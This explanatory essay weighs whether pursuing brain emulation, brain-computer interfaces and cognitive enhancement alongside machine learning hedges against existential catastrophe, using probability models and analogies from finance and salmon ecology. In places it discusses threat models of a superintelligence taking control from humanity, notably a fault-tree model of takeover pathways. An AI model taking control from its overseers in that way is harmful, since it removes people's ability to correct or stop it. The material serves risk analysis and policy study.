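# Pursuing Several Routes to Advanced Intelligence at Once as a Hedge Against Failure

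## The routes and the two failures to be hedged

Several lines of research might produce intelligence well beyond today's human level. Machine learning, which builds AI by training software on data, is far ahead of the rest. The main alternatives are brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and cognitive enhancement. Since the early 2000s, a fairly small group of philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters has debated whether humanity should pursue some of these alongside machine learning, or ahead of it, as a hedge. In finance, a hedge is a second bet that pays out when the first one loses. It is less obvious what would count as losing here, and people who recommend a hedge have had two quite different losses in mind.

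The goal of these routes is usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, used the word for any intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher bar by describing a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

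### Four routes and an unintended fifth

Machine learning uses large amounts of data and computing power. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the software until it performs well, but they only partly understand how the resulting system works. Genewein and colleagues write that human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations within a decade.

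The central safety problem on this route is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points to two difficulties with it. First, cultures disagree about what the values are, and even one person can hold conflicting views about them. Second, aligning one system does not align the next, so a developer who aligns its own AI has done nothing about a rival's. This limits any hedge, since reaching advanced intelligence safely by one route leaves the other routes open.

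Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, aims to reproduce a particular brain in software closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. Bostrom set out the steps in The Conversation in 2014. A laboratory would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then map the connections between neurons. Modellers would combine that map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large enough computer would run the result. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

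A good copy of a human brain would be a digital person with the original's beliefs, desires and personality, whom an operator could duplicate or run faster. A poorer copy might do some human tasks but be unlike a person in other ways. Such software is called partial brain emulation. It reproduces some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing a person.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. According to *SRG 4*, the next instalment of the reading-group notes, existing devices relieve Parkinson's disease and let some paralysed patients communicate and steer robot arms. As a route to higher intelligence, the interface would produce a hybrid, a person whose implant supplies abilities such as perfect recall or instant arithmetic.

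Cognitive enhancement raises human mental ability by biological means such as genetics, drugs or training. Better nutrition already brings modest gains. The radical proposals are genetic, and include iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into one human generation, and "spell-checking", which would remove the mutations found throughout human genomes. According to *SRG 4*, such technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. A participant in the reading group replied that even someone far more able than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to master every field at once. Enhancement therefore yields very able people, and its value as a hedge depends on what they do.

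Neuromorphic AI borrows the brain's methods without copying any individual's brain. Engineers can try to build it deliberately, but this debate is mostly about building it by accident. A programme that aims at emulation has to learn a good deal about how brains compute, and engineers can use that knowledge in a machine long before anyone can copy a person. Bostrom, in The Conversation, expected emulation work to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it achieved even a crude emulation. He disliked the prospect because the builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. The accident does not look imminent, since *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, describes current knowledge of how to build neuromorphic systems as very limited.

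### Bostrom's list of paths

Bostrom's book lists five paths. His "artificial intelligence" is broader than machine learning and covers neuromorphic designs. He also includes networks and organisations, meaning groups of people who become collectively smarter through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling what they know.

| Path | Could it reach superintelligence unaided? | Bostrom's view in 2014 |
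|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | The way there is unclear, and the last stretch may be sudden |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes | Enough incremental progress in existing technologies should get there |
| Biological cognition | Perhaps, in a weak form | Likely to work in time, and smarter people would also speed up the machine paths |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely | Surgery is risky, the senses are hard to beat, and the rest of the brain remains a bottleneck |
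| Networks and organisations | Perhaps, as a collective | Already improving gradually |

*SRG 4* summarises the chapter as saying that most of these paths probably lead to machine superintelligence anyway. Bostrom also predicted that humanity will probably get there somehow because there are so many paths. One reader in the group disagreed, writing that only digital minds had a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now, and that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The reader was objecting to the forecast, but the objection is stronger against the hedge. If progress on one route contributes to another, or a single obstacle blocks several, five routes give much less insurance than five independent ones would.

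### Failing to arrive, and arriving badly

One failure that a hedge might cover is that no route produces advanced intelligence, because machine learning stalls and nothing replaces it. Pursuing extra routes insures against this, since only one has to succeed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep emulation under consideration. Emulation faces different technical bottlenecks, so stagnation in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's leading systems, need not hold it back as much.

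Researchers disagree about how much it would matter if advanced intelligence never arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patients are people now alive, all of whom will die without some great advance in medicine. Bostrom finds that, from their standpoint, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

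How much delay is acceptable depends on whose interests count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) takes an impersonal standpoint that gives future people the same weight as present ones. On a conservative estimate, the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives, so almost any delay would seem worthwhile if it improved safety.

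The loss in that calculation is the other failure: a route delivers, and the result is an existential catastrophe. The term means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Extinction by itself makes a poor definition, as Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity eventually whatever anyone does. Extinction is catastrophic when it comes early. Bostrom distinguishes four classes:

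- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives and never reaches that level.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

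"Humanity" here means all intelligent life that originates on Earth. This definition matters because some of the routes would change what people are. Under this definition, a species that had changed itself until it was no longer biologically recognizable would not necessarily have suffered a catastrophe, and permanently preventing such changes might be one.

The two failures overlap if no route ever produces advanced intelligence because civilisation has permanently stagnated, which is itself an existential catastrophe. A delay of fifty or two hundred years is not an existential catastrophe.

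Apart from that overlap, reducing the chance of one failure can increase the chance of the other. Suppose a government fears that machine learning will stall, so it funds brain scanning and neuroscience as a second route to superintelligence. To use invented numbers, machine learning has a 40 percent chance of stalling for the rest of the century. If it does, the brain programme has a 50 percent chance of still producing superintelligence in that time, through a neuromorphic AI that nobody fully understands. The programme then cuts the chance of getting no superintelligence this century from 40 percent to 20, which is a success if the only goal is for superintelligence to arrive. But if half of the arrivals by this route end in catastrophe, the programme also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

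A new route helps against a bad arrival when it replaces something more dangerous or makes it safer. A route that would mature after the catastrophe does neither. *Futures with Digital Minds* makes the related point that the risk of an earlier catastrophe limits the probability that a slow technology, such as emulation, will produce the first digital minds.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using policy to influence the order in which technologies arrive goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For instance,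 it would aim to develop vaccines and sensors before biological weapons.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom manufacture of machines, because superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might be worth having early if it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI, since it would greatly help uploading. He also put intelligence augmentation among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible.

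Differential technological development differs from diversification. Funding every route equally may leave the order in which technologies arrive unchanged, and someone who follows Bostrom's principle may want to take resources from one route to support another. The principle also requires a judgment about which technologies are protective, and Nielsen doubts that anyone can make it reliably far in advance. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, as Bostrom did in 2002. Well-informed people also disagree completely about brain-computer interfaces. Some tell Nielsen that these are obviously defensive because they may help humans keep up with machines, while others find them obviously offensive because they may let companies or governments dominate individuals.

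A few years after Bostrom's paper, an online essay urged humanity to hedge by working towards emulation. Its author thought uploading a mind was simpler than designing a safe AI, and compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI they believe is friendly and give it access to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand leading engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can stop them, but nobody can stop the AI if the scientists are wrong about it.

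Carl Shulman, who was working on the risks of both technologies, replied that he shared the preference. Researchers at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two centres of early work on AI risk, agreed that it would probably be better for emulations to come first, though Shulman warned that further analysis might change that judgment. He found it much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra effort. The theory behind safe AI and the institutions for governing emulations might each need a long head start that no later spending could replace. Brain scanning might lead to brain-like AI well before it led to any emulation. Work on whichever transition gives the least warning might also be worth more, because fewer people will prepare for it unprompted.

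Discussions of hedging can easily overlook Shulman's distinction. A technology can be the most likely way to survive and still be a poor use of additional money, if others already fund it well or if the money mostly speeds up something else. Salamon separated the two questions in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. Salamon judged that emulation would probably improve humanity's odds, but was least sure whether anyone could make it come first.

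The routes also compete for funding with work that is not a route. In a post on how the vocabulary has grown, Convergence Analysis traces a broader principle, differential intellectual progress, to Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon. Applied to AI, it means that progress on safety should outpace progress on capability. On that principle, an emulation laboratory competes for funding with alignment research as much as with another laboratory.

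The best-known recent advice to pursue several routes comes from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A page there, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, discusses what to do after AI development has been shut down. It names enhanced human intelligence as the most promising option and urges humanity to look into several non-AI paths instead of "putting all its eggs in one basket". It does not support pursuing every route at once, and warns that enhancement would not work as a plan alongside AI development because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades, which an arms race would not allow.

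No such shutdown has happened. Given that machine learning is the leading route and is still advancing, does work on emulation, interfaces and enhancement make an existential catastrophe more or less likely?

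## When an added route lowers the risk and when it raises it

Whether an added route lowers or raises the risk depends on how the routes combine. People who argue about hedging usually assume one of four arrangements: one success is enough, any disaster is final, the first arrival decides everything that follows, or emulation arrives first and machine learning follows later anyway. Each arrangement has its own formula, and the same estimates can imply that an extra route lowers the risk under one and raises it under another. The probabilities and rates in the worked examples are invented for illustration unless a named source supplies them.

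### One success is enough

Suppose several routes might work and only one has to. Write pᵢ for the chance that route i succeeds. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure:

chance that all fail = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three routes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 65.7 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single route.

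This fits the fear that advanced intelligence will never arrive. It also fits a hopeful view of safety, in which failures are survivable and one well-behaved superintelligence would protect everyone from badly behaved ones. In both cases a failed attempt does no harm, so an extra route can only help, and the only argument against it is its cost.

If each route independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the first adds 30 percentage points to the overall chance, the second 21 and the third 14.7. The gains shrink because a new route matters only if all the others fail. An emulation programme with a 10 percent chance of success therefore adds six points for someone who gives machine learning a 40 percent chance, but only half a point for someone who gives it 95 percent.

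The weak assumption is that the routes succeed or fail independently. If a single obstacle would stop all three, pursuing three routes that each have a 30 percent chance of success is no more likely to work than pursuing one.

### Any disaster is final

Now let pᵢ be the chance that route i causes an existential catastrophe, which no success elsewhere can undo. The formula is

chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

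Three independent routes at 10 percent each all stay safe with probability 72.9 percent, so the chance of disaster is 27.1 percent.

Under this formula, adding a route never reduces the total risk, however safe the route is. If machine learning carries a 20 percent risk, adding a route with a risk of only 1 percent brings the total to 20.8 percent. An added route can still help, but only by lowering the risk of another route, for example by drawing talent away from machine learning or by showing engineers how to make it safer. Shared causes of failure now lower the total instead of raising it. If the three routes each carry a 10 percent risk, the total is 27.1 percent when the risks are independent, but only 10 percent when one flaw would ruin all three routes or none of them.

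This assumes a future in which different groups keep acquiring powerful technologies and nobody can stop the next one. That assumption follows naturally from Nielsen's point that aligning one system does not align a rival's. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) does the same calculation for dangers other than AI. He takes three estimates for this century from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for a remaining group. Treating them as independent, he gets a combined risk of about 8 percent, not far below Ord's 10 percent for AI.

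*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) has this structure in part. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for nuclear plants, which starts with the accident at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. An event above an AND gate requires every event below it, while an event above an OR gate requires only one. At the top of this tree is a catastrophe in which a superintelligence takes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen, including that somebody builds an AI capable of improving itself. That condition sits above an OR gate, whose branches include neuromorphic AI, other new designs and whole brain emulation.

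Adding a branch to an OR gate can raise the probability of the event above it but never lower it. Emulation therefore counts as one more way to reach catastrophe if the other five conditions stay as likely as before, but they might not. One of those conditions is that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, so a route on which those attempts usually succeed adds much less to the probability of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum also list human enhancement, including mind uploading and brain-computer interfaces, as a possible safeguard. Enhanced people might keep up with a slowly improving AI, but they might also build an unsafe one or arrive too late. Uploading is therefore both a hazard and a protection in the model. Barrett and Baum found the probabilities too uncertain to fill in, so the model can't be used to determine which matters more.

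### The first arrival decides

Suppose instead that the first superintelligence can stop any other from taking over. Barrett and Baum call this AI enforcement, and note that the first system's designers must have built it to do this. A dangerous route that comes second then does no harm, so the risk depends on which route comes first and how dangerous it is when it does.

Working this out requires a rate of arrival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains the mathematics for catastrophes. A hazard rate is the chance per month that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the event has happened. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent.

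The arrival of a technology works the same way. Write λᵢ for the arrival rate of route i. A constant rate of 0.10 a year means a 63 percent chance of arrival within ten years and an average wait of 1/0.10, or ten years. When several routes with constant, independent rates race each other, each route's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate. If qᵢ is the chance of disaster when route i comes first, the overall risk is an average of the qᵢ weighted by those shares:

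risk = Σλᵢqᵢ / Σλᵢ

If machine learning has a rate of 0.10 a year and a 20 percent chance of disaster, the risk from pursuing it alone is 20 percent. Adding emulation, with a rate of 0.01 a year and a 5 percent chance of disaster, lowers the risk to (0.10 × 20 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.11, or 18.6 percent.

As long as the qᵢ stay fixed, a new route lowers the risk whenever it is safer than the average of the routes already in the race. Its speed affects only the size of the change. In this example, emulation is 15 percentage points safer than that average but comes first in only one future out of eleven, so the total risk falls by 1.4 points.

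It is hard to say how often emulation would come first. The closest thing to a published estimate is in *Futures with Digital Minds*, where 67 experts estimated how likely each kind of conscious computer system is to exist first. On average they gave machine learning 47.1 percent, brain simulation 18.0 percent and other systems 12.2 percent, with 24.5 percent on no such system ever existing. Taken at face value, these figures make machine learning 2.6 times as likely as brain simulation to come first, rather than ten times, as in the example. With the example's invented chances of disaster, and leaving out the other systems, the risk would fall to 15.9 percent.

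But the experts were answering a question about consciousness, and they thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of it, with average probabilities of 81.3 and 64.7 percent. Some of the 18.0 percent therefore covers futures in which very powerful machine learning comes first but is not conscious, so emulation's share should be smaller for superintelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on whether to fund emulation research, estimates that human-level AI is probably five to ten years away and argues that emulation is unlikely to come before it, which would make even one in eleven a high estimate for emulation.

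### A safer arrival or a later one

The formula holds each route's danger fixed, but adding a route also makes the first arrival likely to come sooner. Adding emulation raises the total rate from 0.10 to 0.11, which shortens the expected time to the first arrival from 10 years to 9.1. Having less time to prepare might make machine learning more dangerous. If its chance of disaster rises above 21.5 percent, adding emulation no longer lowers the overall risk.

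In this model, adding emulation does not make machine learning arrive any sooner. Emulation arrives first mostly in futures where machine learning would have been slow, so the futures where machine learning still arrives first tend to be the faster ones. The hedge therefore changes the outcome only in the one in eleven futures where emulation arrives first. In those futures, machine learning would have arrived ten years later on average, after ten more years of safety work. The hedge helps if emulation's 5 percent risk is lower than the risk of that later, better-prepared arrival.

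Whether the risk is lower depends on how fast safety work reduces the danger. If machine learning's risk falls by the same amount each year, the break-even rate in this example is about 1.65 percentage points a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He calls both figures very uncertain. At that rate, the hedge still helps, but the total risk falls to 19.5 percent instead of 18.6.

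*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research would speed up machine learning itself. If so, pursuing emulation looks worse, because it leaves less time to prepare in every future.

Two policies can lower the risk equally even though one brings the first arrival forward and the other delays it. Doubling emulation's rate to 0.02 lowers the risk to 17.5 percent and brings the expected first arrival forward to 8.3 years. Halving machine learning's rate to 0.05, with emulation left at 0.01, also lowers the risk to 17.5 percent, because the risk depends only on the ratio between the rates. But it lengthens the expected wait to 16.7 years. Anyone who values preparation time should prefer slowing the dangerous route to speeding up the safe one, if both are possible at similar cost.

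Estimates of what that time is worth vary widely. McAleese assumes a straight line, so each year is worth the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to deploy human-level AI. In its model, the chance of alignment is almost zero with immediate deployment and rises with research time, but with diminishing returns, so the earliest years of preparation are worth the most.

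Gan's model starts later, when an AI can already fully automate software engineering. Based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development continues at full speed. Gan then has the lab put all its computing power into safety research for a time before following the original path, with no milestone delayed by more than 12 months. Because computing power keeps growing, the lab can repeat that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety, which lowers the risk to 8 percent. That is a far larger reduction for a year's delay than McAleese's one point, but it holds only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how productive it is.

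In Bostrom's 2026 timing model, safety work proceeds at a moderate pace until researchers have the actual system to study, then very rapidly for weeks or months, and then fast for perhaps another year before the easier problems run out. If he is right, losing a year of preparation now does less harm than losing a few months once the system exists. In his simpler model, where safety work progresses at a constant rate, a very fast or very slow rate favours launching early, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. However, his analysis counts only the interests of people now alive, which strengthens the case for launching early.

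An earlier arrival also has a benefit, because a safe superintelligence could end other dangers sooner. McAleese divides these into state risks, which build up the longer humanity is exposed to them, and step risks, which come with a particular event such as the introduction of a new technology. By his estimate, state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war total about 0.003 percent a year, and a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by around 300 times as much, so state risks give almost no reason to hurry.

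Step risks from other technologies are a better reason to develop superintelligence sooner. They are why Bostrom, in 2002, wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. McAleese calls this the reordering strategy and warns that it can backfire, because hurrying leaves less time for alignment. The same objection applies to rushing emulation to get ahead of machine learning.

### When arrival rates rise over time

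A constant arrival rate is convenient but wrong for emulation. A rate of 0.01 a year implies a 1 percent chance that emulation arrives this year, even though nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Emulation also needs several steps in sequence, so its arrival rate is close to zero until the last step is nearly ready, and may then climb quickly.

Medical statisticians deal with a similar problem when a patient might go into hospital or die and they need to know which will happen first. They call the events competing risks. As *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* explains, each type of event has its own hazard, which can change over time, and the total hazard at any moment is the sum. The chance that route k has come first by time t is then

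Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

where hₖ(u) is route k's rate at time u and S(u) is the chance that nothing has arrived by then. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality* applies this formula to HIV patients, who may stop treatment or die. For superintelligence, it means that a high arrival rate is worth little to a route if the race is probably over before the rate becomes high.

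Suppose emulation is impossible for 20 years and then has an arrival rate of 0.05 a year, five times the rate in the earlier example. Machine learning's rate stays at 0.10. There is a 13.5 percent chance that machine learning has not arrived after 20 years, and in that case emulation has a one-in-three chance of arriving first. Emulation's overall chance of arriving first is therefore 4.5 percent, half its chance under the low constant rate, and the total risk falls only from 20 percent to 19.3 percent.

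If machine learning's rate also rises, emulation provides hardly any hedge. If that rate starts at 0.10 and increases by 0.01 every year, there is a 1.8 percent chance that machine learning has not arrived after 20 years, and emulation's chance of coming first is below 0.3 percent. If both rates rise in proportion, the odds of each coming first stay the same, and both tend to arrive sooner. Emulation becomes more likely to come first only if its rate rises proportionally faster, or if something such as a technical stall or an enforced pause holds machine learning back.

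The forecasts give some reason to worry about the unfavourable case. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. In the survey of AI researchers it cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Each revision like this raises machine learning's near-term rate, so a slow route loses much of its chance of coming first unless its own forecast also improves.

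### Two transitions

Emulation might win the race without ending it. A world of emulated people could still go on to build more powerful machine intelligence, and so would face a second transition. To come through safely, humanity then has to survive both. If qₑ is the risk from the arrival of emulation, and qₐ|ₑ is the risk from the later machine transition in a world that already has emulations, then

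risk = 1 − (1 − qₑ)(1 − qₐ|ₑ)

This resembles the formula for the case where any disaster is final. But qₐ|ₑ is a conditional probability, so the two risks need not be independent. The machine transition may be safer or more dangerous than it would have been without emulations.

Suppose going directly to advanced machine intelligence carries a 20 percent risk and the arrival of emulation carries a 5 percent risk. Developing emulation first lowers the total risk only if the later transition to machine intelligence carries a risk below 15.8 percent. If that later risk is 10 percent, the total is 14.5 percent. If emulation does nothing to make machines safer and the later risk remains 20 percent, the total is 24 percent, which is higher than the risk of going directly.

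In general, if qₐ is the risk of the direct route, the later risk must be below (qₐ − qₑ)/(1 − qₑ). A pessimist can meet this condition more easily than an optimist. Someone who puts the direct risk at 50 percent needs a later risk below 47.4 percent, a small improvement. Someone who puts it at 10 percent needs a later risk below 5.3 percent, little more than half the direct risk.

Part of the improvement might come from extra time. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, an emulation era that delayed the machine transition by a little over four years would lower the risk from 20 percent to 15.8 percent. This assumes that emulated researchers would delay advanced machine intelligence, but they might just as easily speed it up.

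*Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his conclusion that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the net effect is unclear once the risk from a second transition is included. He expected the second transition to be less explosive, though, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new machines appeared.

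The second transition also weakens the hedge in the race between routes. In the earlier example with constant rates, adding emulation lowered the total risk from 20 percent to 18.6 percent. If a machine transition with a 10 percent risk follows whenever emulation wins, the total is 19.5 percent. If the later risk is still 20 percent, the total is 20.4 percent, so adding emulation raises the risk even though emulation itself is four times safer than machine learning.

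### The same estimates, different answers

Two people can therefore agree that machine learning carries a 20 percent risk and emulation 5 percent, and still disagree about whether to fund emulation.

| Structure | View of the future | Risk with machine learning alone | Risk with emulation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Failures are survivable, and one safe system protects everyone | 20% | 1% |
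| Any disaster is final | Both routes arrive and neither can restrain the other | 20% | 24% |
| The first arrival decides | The first system prevents any rival, with rates of 0.10 and 0.01 a year | 20% | 18.6% |
| Two transitions | Emulation comes first and advanced machines follow | 20% | 14.5% if the later machine risk is 10%; 24% if it is 20% |

The 1 percent in the first row is the chance that both routes fail. Hedging looks appealing at that figure largely because we assume that failure is survivable, and an existential catastrophe, by definition, is not. The argument for pursuing several routes because "one of them should work" therefore suits the fear of getting no superintelligence much better than the fear of getting a bad one.

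Someone unsure whether "the first arrival decides" or "any disaster is final" can give each a probability and use those to take a weighted average of the 18.6 and 24 percent in the table. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning probabilities in this way when they could not tell whether certain safety measures were alternatives or whether an AI would need all of them, and they marked those gates "AND/OR?" in their diagram. With the weighted average, emulation lowers the risk only for someone at least 75 percent confident that the first arrival decides, because it adds 4 percentage points of risk if that person is wrong and removes only 1.4 if they are right.

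Better forecasts of the overall risk would not settle the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the general point that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a given action would change the figure. It recommends asking forecasters conditional questions instead. For this hedge, useful questions would be how likely emulation is to come first if a funder doubles the budget for it, and how dangerous advanced machine intelligence would be in a world that already had emulations.

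*Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's list of circumstances that favour promoting emulation, and the list fits these formulas closely. Pessimism about solving the AI control problem means a high risk for machine learning, and little concern about a second transition means a low qₐ|ₑ. Little concern about a world with many competing powers makes it less important that the first arrival should decide everything. Bostrom also asks whether emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, which would give emulation a real chance of coming first. Someone who expects emulation to arrive decades after machine learning can accept all the other conditions and still find that an emulation programme changes the total risk by a fraction of a percentage point.

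## Diversity as insurance in ecology and finance

People who favour a hedge usually begin with the old advice not to put all your eggs in one basket, which Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023) trace back to Cervantes in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. Investors and ecologists have both worked out when the advice holds, and the conditions are fairly strict.

### Variance in a portfolio

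In finance, a common measure of risk is variance, the average squared distance of a return from its mean. Suppose an investor splits some money equally among n holdings. Each holding has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall in step and 0 if they show no tendency to move together. Each holding contributes σ²/n² to the total by itself, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ²/n². Adding these up gives

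portfolio variance = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

A portfolio split equally among four uncorrelated holdings of equal variance has a quarter of the variance of one holding. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, four holdings still have 62.5 percent of it, ten have 55 percent, and no number of holdings can bring it below 50 percent. Investors call the variance that adding holdings cannot remove systematic risk. Two uncorrelated holdings have slightly less variance than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5, so an investor reduces risk more by finding one uncorrelated holding than by buying hundreds of correlated ones.

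The formula also assumes equal shares. An investor who keeps 90 percent of the money in one holding and 10 percent in an uncorrelated second one still bears 82 percent of the variance of a single holding. If all the holdings have the same average return, diversification does not change that average, but it makes both very good and very bad years rarer.

### Salmon runs as holdings

Ecologists have borrowed this theory and treat populations or species as the holdings. Their version is called the insurance hypothesis. *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (Kunze, Petchey and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Yachi and Loreau (1999). The hypothesis is that communities with many species fluctuate less than those with few. A larger set of species is more likely to include some that can withstand a given disturbance, and species that have their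 good and bad years at different times offset one another.

The number of species is only a rough guide to how much insurance an ecosystem has. *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003) drew attention to response diversity, the range of ways in which species that do the same job react to environmental change. Walker and colleagues give the example of a coral reef where sea urchins, small territorial fish and wide-ranging schools of larger fish all keep algae in check. A local storm may kill the urchins and the territorial fish, but the larger fish can still control the algae. Three species that would all die in the same storm would control the algae equally well in calm weather but provide no insurance against the storm.

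The best-known measurement comes from Bristol Bay in Alaska, where several hundred separate populations of sockeye salmon breed. The fish return to their birthplace to spawn, so each population has its own habits. According to Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity*, some young salmon spend one year in fresh water and others two, and adults return at different points in the season. A bad year for one population can therefore be a good year for another.

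In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) used five decades of data to find that the total annual salmon return to Bristol Bay varied 2.2 times less than it would if the bay held a single homogeneous population. They also simulated the fishery without this diversity and found that closures would have been ten times as frequent. InvestigateWest reports that fishermen in the simulation had to sit out every second or third season, whereas the real fishery had last closed in 1973.

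Several hundred independent populations would have reduced the variability much further. If variability here means standard deviation relative to the mean, and the populations are of equal size, the portfolio formula gives a 2.2-fold reduction when the average correlation is about 0.2. At that correlation, five populations would cut variability by 40 percent, compared with 55 percent for several hundred. Pursuing only four or five routes to advanced intelligence could therefore provide much of the protection that many routes would, provided the routes are as weakly correlated as the Alaskan salmon populations.

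### How portfolios fail

California's Central Valley also had salmon in several rivers, but in 2008 managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. Carlson and Satterthwaite (2011), in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, compared the first and last 25 years of records from 1957 to 2008. In the Sacramento basin, pooling five rivers reduced variability by 46 percent in the early period but only 28 percent in the later one. The number of rivers stayed the same, but the average correlation between them rose from 0.23 to 0.39.

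Dams had cut the salmon off from much of their habitat, and managers had set up hatcheries to compensate. Fish moved between hatcheries and strayed between rivers until the populations were genetically indistinguishable. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar trend in the Snake River basin, where more than 90 percent of Chinook populations became more synchronised over 40 years as hatchery production grew. Bristol Bay showed no such trend.

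Carlson and Satterthwaite also found that a small stock does little to steady a large one. Runs in the San Joaquin rivers, in the south of the Central Valley, were only weakly correlated with those in the Sacramento rivers, which should have made them good insurance. But the Sacramento runs were about ten times larger, so adding the San Joaquin fish reduced the variability of the total by only 2 percent.

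Brain emulation and the other slow routes are in a similar position beside machine learning, though the comparison is not exact. A fishery's total is the sum of its runs, so the size of each run determines its weight. A research route's weight depends on what it would deliver and when, and a small laboratory could in principle deliver something decisive. Anyone who defends a small emulation programme as a hedge needs to argue that it could do this, because a low correlation with machine learning isn't enough.

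Walker and colleagues describe how banks diversified to protect themselves before the crisis of 2007–2008 but used similar models of risk. This made their responses more alike across the sector and left the whole system exposed. They also warn of "false" response diversity. For example, a fishing family may start selling and repairing gear for a second income, but if the fish disappeared, it would lose its customers as well as its catch.

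Some routes to intelligence that seem separate could have this problem. Brain emulation needs a very large computer, so a long shortage of advanced chips might hold back both emulation and machine learning. Genetic enhancement would be less affected. Engineers call this kind of weakness common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

### Sudden shocks

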